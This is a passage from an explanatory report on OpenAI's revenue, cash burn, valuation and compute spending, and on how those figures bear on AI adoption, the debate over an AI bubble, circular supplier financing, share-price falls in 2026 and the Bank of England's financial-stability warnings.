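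OpenAI had over $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to cover the roughly $40 billion it is forecast to burn in 2027. That forecast assumes revenue of about $105 billion. If sales stayed at the current pace of $50 billion a year, revenue would be $55 billion lower. OpenAI would also spend less on serving customers, so at the 2025 gross margin its burn would rise by about $24 billion, to $64 billion, unless it cut other spending. It will need more outside money in the longer term anyway. The July presentation projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. That was less than the $305 billion projected in May, and Stan notes that burn can fall while compute spending rises because partners finance much of the construction.

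### Does compute produce revenue?

OpenAI justifies spending this much by arguing that compute brings in revenue. Friar describes a loop in which compute produces better models, these attract more users, and the revenue pays for more compute. Friar's figures work out to about $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt of compute in each year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds that as AI gets cheaper, more work becomes worth doing with it.

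The steady ratio of revenue to compute doesn't show which causes the other. Friar acknowledges that usage sometimes runs ahead of capacity, and says that OpenAI commits capital "against real demand signals". To that extent, revenue or the prospect of it leads to compute. More inference capacity lets a company serve customers it would otherwise turn away, but nearly three-quarters of the 2024 compute spending went to research, which pays off only if it leads to a model that people want to buy.

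Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with a strong version of OpenAI's case. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic almost certainly had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet its quarterly revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter it led by $7 billion, and on the available estimates, gross reporting alone can't explain a gap that large. Epoch AI also describes Anthropic as securing more compute in response to fast-growing demand, so in Anthropic's case the demand seems to have come before the added compute.

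OpenAI's results in autumn 2026 support the same conclusion. Its spending accelerated in the second half of the year, but its annualized revenue didn't grow in October or November. Two months is a short period, and new capacity may take longer to raise revenue. But a model that disappointed customers reportedly caused the stall, and more capacity to run it would not have fixed that.

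## The figure as evidence on AI adoption and on a bubble

On the day OpenAI announced the $10 billion, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth* that the company's revenue is a useful indicator of where generative AI is heading and often comes up in conversations about whether the current bubble can last. Optimists cite the figure as evidence that people find AI useful, while sceptics compare it with the industry's costs and the prices investors pay for stakes in it.

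### Revenue as a measure of progress

Revenue is better evidence that customers value a product than benchmark scores or surveys are, because customers have to spend money to generate it. A benchmark score shows how a model does on a fixed set of test problems, and a survey depends on what people say about their own use of AI.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, builds on this idea. It put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. You and Bye take this as a measure of how useful current models are, since customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for them. They also calculate that AI revenue would match the size of the world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year, though they don't forecast that it will.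 They argue that either growth will slow before then or AI will transform the economy, so each further year of fast growth is evidence about which will happen.

What the growth indicates depends on its cause. Some of it comes from diffusion, as more customers adopt existing models, and this slows as the market fills. The rest comes from progress, as people find new uses for better models. A revenue total doesn't show how much each contributes, and You and Bye can't separate them either.

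A forecasting survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gives some evidence that revenue adds information. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 421 people responded between the end of November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
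| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench score (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents were unusually bullish about AI, yet revenue was nearly twice their forecast. By June 2025, OpenAI's $10 billion and Anthropic's $3 billion already made up most of the $16 billion the respondents expected by December.

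Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting point of $4.7 billion based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct base, so the outdated base explains roughly 40% of the miss. A few forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did a little better in February 2025, with a median of $18.2 billion (*What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported*, 2025), but the outcome was still above their upper quartile of $26.2 billion.

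Models that scored roughly as expected on most benchmarks sold far better than expected. This supports tracking revenue as well as benchmarks, though the evidence comes from only one question over one year.

### Twenty dollars per user

In late March 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly active users, meaning people who use it at least once in a given week. Dividing the June revenue figure by that number gives:

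$10 billion / 500 million = $20 a year per weekly user

The true average for ChatGPT was probably lower, because the $10 billion included API sales to developers and the number of users had probably grown since March.

The $20-a-year average combines a small group of users who paid hundreds of dollars a year with a very large group who paid nothing. ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan for individuals, cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. If the whole $10 billion had come from Plus, it would have had about 42 million subscribers, or 8% of weekly users. The paying share was probably smaller, because some of the revenue came from API sales and more expensive plans.

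By early 2026, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users and annualized revenue of about $25 billion, and average revenue per weekly user had risen to $28. Revenue had grown 2.5-fold and users 1.8-fold, so user growth accounted for most of the increase in revenue. Under 6% of weekly users subscribed.

Paoli explains that the 3 million paying business users OpenAI reported in June 2025 were individual users of ChatGPT Enterprise, Team and Edu, the versions for workplaces and universities, not companies. One large employer could account for thousands of them. Later counts may not be comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* gives 9 million in spring 2026, "a fourfold increase since September 2025". That implies 2.25 million in September, fewer than in June, so either the definition changed or the multiple is wrong.

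### What other evidence shows

Other data also show that business adoption was rising, but they differ on how far it had gone. Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software, found in 2025 that 44% of US companies paid for AI tools, up from 5% in 2023, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*. Ramp's index draws on its own customers, who are probably keener on new software than the average business. The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of firms, and in mid-2025 only about 9% to 10% of them said they used AI to produce goods or services. The Census question is also narrower, since a company can pay for ChatGPT accounts without using them in what it produces.

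The best evidence on personal use is a large study of ChatGPT conversations by Chatterji, Deming and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They found that more than 70% of messages on consumer plans in mid-2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Much of this use was free, so it added to OpenAI's costs but barely to its revenue. The $10 billion figure therefore greatly understates how many people use AI.

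The figure was a better guide to the size of the industry, at least in 2025, when OpenAI earned more than two-thirds of the revenue of companies built around AI, according to reporting that Paoli cites. By June 2026, OpenAI's run rate of about $29 billion was a sixth of all generative AI revenue, based on an estimate of about $175 billion by the research firm Exponential View, which You and Bye cite. That estimate covers a wider group of companies, so the fall in OpenAI's share looks steeper than it was. But OpenAI's revenue can now stall because customers switch to Anthropic or Google, even if AI use doesn't fall. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services had already fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to January 2026, according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name*. OpenAI's run rate nearly quadrupled over about the same period.

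Revenue is even weaker evidence of productivity. An employer may buy accounts that staff rarely use, or pay for a trial that saves no time. In July 2026 the Bank of England saw "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", according to Radio Royal's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence, Bank of England says*. One month's revenue also doesn't show how many customers will stay.

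### Three claims in the bubble argument

The $10 billion is good evidence that demand for AI is real. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI will become profitable or that AI companies' shares are worth their price, because a company can have eager customers and never cover its costs, and a profitable company's shares can still be overpriced. People who argue about an AI bubble often fail to separate these three claims.

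The investor Mark Cuban defended OpenAI in June 2025 mostly by pointing to demand, telling Fortune that ChatGPT had done the best job of building a brand and that this showed in its sales. Evercore analyst Mark Mahaney also saw an "explosive" market, but thought OpenAI's losses had probably doubled along with its revenue. His guess was close, since the operating loss for the full year rose 2.4-fold.

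Whether the revenue figure is evidence about a bubble also depends on how a bubble is defined. *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), from the investment firm GMO, defines it as any asset whose price is two standard deviations above its long-term real trend. Grantham thinks US shares meet that test. The test uses only prices, so AI revenue can't directly change the result. Most of the argument over OpenAI uses a looser definition, in which a bubble means prices that future profits won't justify.

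### Price against revenue

OpenAI's valuation in June 2025 was $300 billion, or 30 times its annualized revenue. The ratio has since fallen slightly, but the picture changes if booked revenue replaces the run rate:

| Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation / annualized revenue | Valuation / previous year's booked revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | $300 billion | $10 billion | 30 | 81 |
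| April 2026 | $852 billion | about $25 billion | 34 | 65 |
| December 2026 | $1.25 trillion (target) | about $50 billion | 25 | 96 |

The last row uses a valuation that OpenAI was still seeking. It had lowered its target from $1.4 trillion, according to 中财网's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026). *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI had also cut the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had secured about $11 billion by early November. The ratio of 96 is also a little unfair because it uses revenue from 2025, which had ended nearly a year earlier. The ratio is 36 if it uses the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026.

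City AM compares OpenAI with the oil company Saudi Aramco, which listed at about five times its revenue in 2019. A $1 trillion OpenAI would be worth almost 80 times its 2025 revenue. Some gap is reasonable, because Aramco was a mature company and OpenAI's revenue had just grown 3.5-fold in a year. But Aramco was also very profitable, which makes the gap harder to justify.

Damodaran, the New York University finance professor, thinks the focus on annualized revenue is a mistake and likens it to studying a kindergartner's report card. According to 董, he asks how much OpenAI and Anthropic must sell to cover their spending and support valuations above $1 trillion.

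A rough calculation for OpenAI gives an idea of the scale. Suppose investors who pay $1.25 trillion want a return of 12% a year until the end of 2030, and that OpenAI will by then trade at 20 times its profit and keep 25% of revenue as profit:

required value: $1.25 trillion × 1.12⁴ ≈ $1.97 trillion

required profit: $1.97 trillion / 20 ≈ $98 billion

required revenue: $98 billion / 0.25 ≈ $390 billion

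OpenAI's own forecast for 2030 was $280 billion in revenue. At that level it would need a profit margin of 35%, and more if it issued new shares to fund its losses. This isn't impossible, but OpenAI could meet a very ambitious forecast and still disappoint the people who bought in at this price.

Rivals' valuations make the problem harder. Damodaran and the finance professor Bradford Cornell call it a "big market delusion" when investors price each company in a new market as a winner. The investing blog My Investing Notes applies the idea to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose valuations together seem to require more revenue than the market can supply. Whether they do depends on how large the market gets, which You and Bye hope to learn from revenue growth.

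### Selling below cost

Another argument is that OpenAI's sales are high because its prices are too low. Mind Matters (2026) holds that AI companies underpriced their products to grow quickly and now can't pay their cloud suppliers.

The audited accounts count against Zitron's stronger claim that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. They support a weaker claim, because research and other costs still left OpenAI with a large operating loss. If OpenAI had to raise prices to cover all its costs, some customers would leave, and nobody knows how many. The $10 billion therefore reflected demand at prices subsidized by investors.

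Anthropic's results suggest that a leading AI company could break even without raising prices much. The newsletter A Letter a Day reported that Anthropic was on course for its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, and its third-quarter loss was small. These results are better evidence for AI as a business than for OpenAI, which had less revenue than Anthropic and much higher costs.

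### Suppliers who are also investors

Some of OpenAI's suppliers also invest in it. City AM lists a $100 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, and a $300 billion data center deal with the cloud company Oracle. Fortune's *When the music stops* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which Nvidia invests in the cloud company CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents their capacity to OpenAI.

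Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier gives its customer money, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher sales. Defenders call it ordinary vendor financing, in which a company funds a customer it believes in. Both descriptions fit. The arrangement works if OpenAI eventually earns enough from its own customers to pay for the computing, but if it doesn't, the supplier loses both the investment and the sales.

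Circular deals mainly inflate the revenue of OpenAI's suppliers, though, not its own. Two of OpenAI's large investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, paid it about $1.2 billion in 2025, or 9% of its revenue. Other investors and the start-ups they fund may also have bought from it. But unless those purchases were far larger, most of OpenAI's revenue came from people and businesses with no stake in it.

Analysts disagree on how binding the computing contracts are. Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook warned in April 2026 that without faster growth they would become "the most expensive fixed-cost bet in technology history". Gene Munster, whose investment firm holds OpenAI shares, says the contracts depend on OpenAI's growth. If Munster is right, a shortfall in growth would be less dangerous for OpenAI, but more of the loss would fall on its suppliers, who would have to find other customers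 for what they built.

### Paying for the data centers

The same problem exists for the industry as a whole. Nothing Linear's *The AI Bubble?* cites an estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that AI must eventually earn about $3 trillion a year to justify the construction now under way. That is twice the roughly $1.5 trillion the industry is spending on infrastructure in 2026. The doubling fits Cahn's 2024 method, which assumes that companies selling AI services need a gross margin of about 50%.

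Revenue would have to grow 17-fold to reach Exponential View's June 2026 figure of $175 billion. That would take about two and a half years if revenue tripled every year. At 50% a year it would take seven, and many of today's chips would be obsolete by then. People who agree on the current numbers can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on how long they expect fast growth to last.

Cahn's total may be too high, because Google and Meta also use their data centers to improve search and advertising, and that income isn't counted as AI sales. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cites AI revenue, heavy use of chips and growing earnings as support for current share prices. AQR, an investment manager, calculates that expensive US shares will bring only modest returns. Dubach, in *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year*, notes that both firms have commercial reasons for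 their views and is not convinced that strong AI businesses justify today's broad market prices. The two firms' positions are compatible, since AI sales can keep growing while people who bought shares at high prices earn little.

### Three falls in share prices

Investors now treat OpenAI's revenue as a gauge of demand for the whole AI supply chain. On 28 April 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets, the tech-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 1%. SoftBank's shares fell nearly 10% in Tokyo, according to Roytburg (2026), in *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*. OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait". Munster accepted that it was true but thought investors were over-analyzing it, since outsiders didn't know whether the missed targets were realistic or deliberately ambitious.

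The fall on 8 October is more revealing because OpenAI's sales had not changed. The press had only corrected the reported figure for its annualized revenue from nearly $70 billion to almost $50 billion. The correction helped push the Nasdaq down 1.25%, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026), though futures on US technology shares recovered the next day. Mark Luschini, a strategist at the brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott, told Bloomberg that investing is very hard when such an important company is partly a black box.

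On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's run rate had stalled about 20% below plan, shares fell further. The Nasdaq was down 2.4% that afternoon, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). The table combines figures from The Next Web and City AM for April with those from 中财网 and Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, for December:

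| Company | Fall in April | Fall on 4 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 7.7% | about 8% |
| CoreWeave | 7.4% | 12% |
| Nvidia | 3% to 4% | almost 8% |
| Broadcom | 3% to 4% | almost 8% |

Other factors also pushed share prices down in December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, and Nvidia looked likely to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Interest rates were high and likely to rise again. These factors probably explain why chip companies' shares fell about twice as far as in April. Shares in Oracle, which depends heavily on its OpenAI contract, fell by about the same amount both times, so the OpenAI news probably mattered in December too.

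Anthropic's shares closed 4% higher that day, so investors seem to have expected it to gain some of the business that OpenAI was losing. If they had thought demand for AI was collapsing, Anthropic's shares should have fallen too. 中财网 also interprets the day as a correction of inflated prices and not a retreat from AI, and notes that suppliers such as Dell still have large backlogs of signed orders. However, the value of those orders depends on the customers' ability to pay.

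### The Bank of England's warning

Falling share prices hurt shareholders, but the AI build-out is increasingly financed with debt, so lenders could lose money too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank puts these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This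 figure counts existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not a forecast of losses.

A cloud company that borrows to build capacity it has contracted to supply to OpenAI must repay its lenders even if OpenAI's sales don't grow enough to fill that capacity. The Bank doesn't predict that this will go wrong, and it credits AI investment with supporting global growth. It also found that recent market swings had caused only limited spillovers and that the UK financial system had been resilient.
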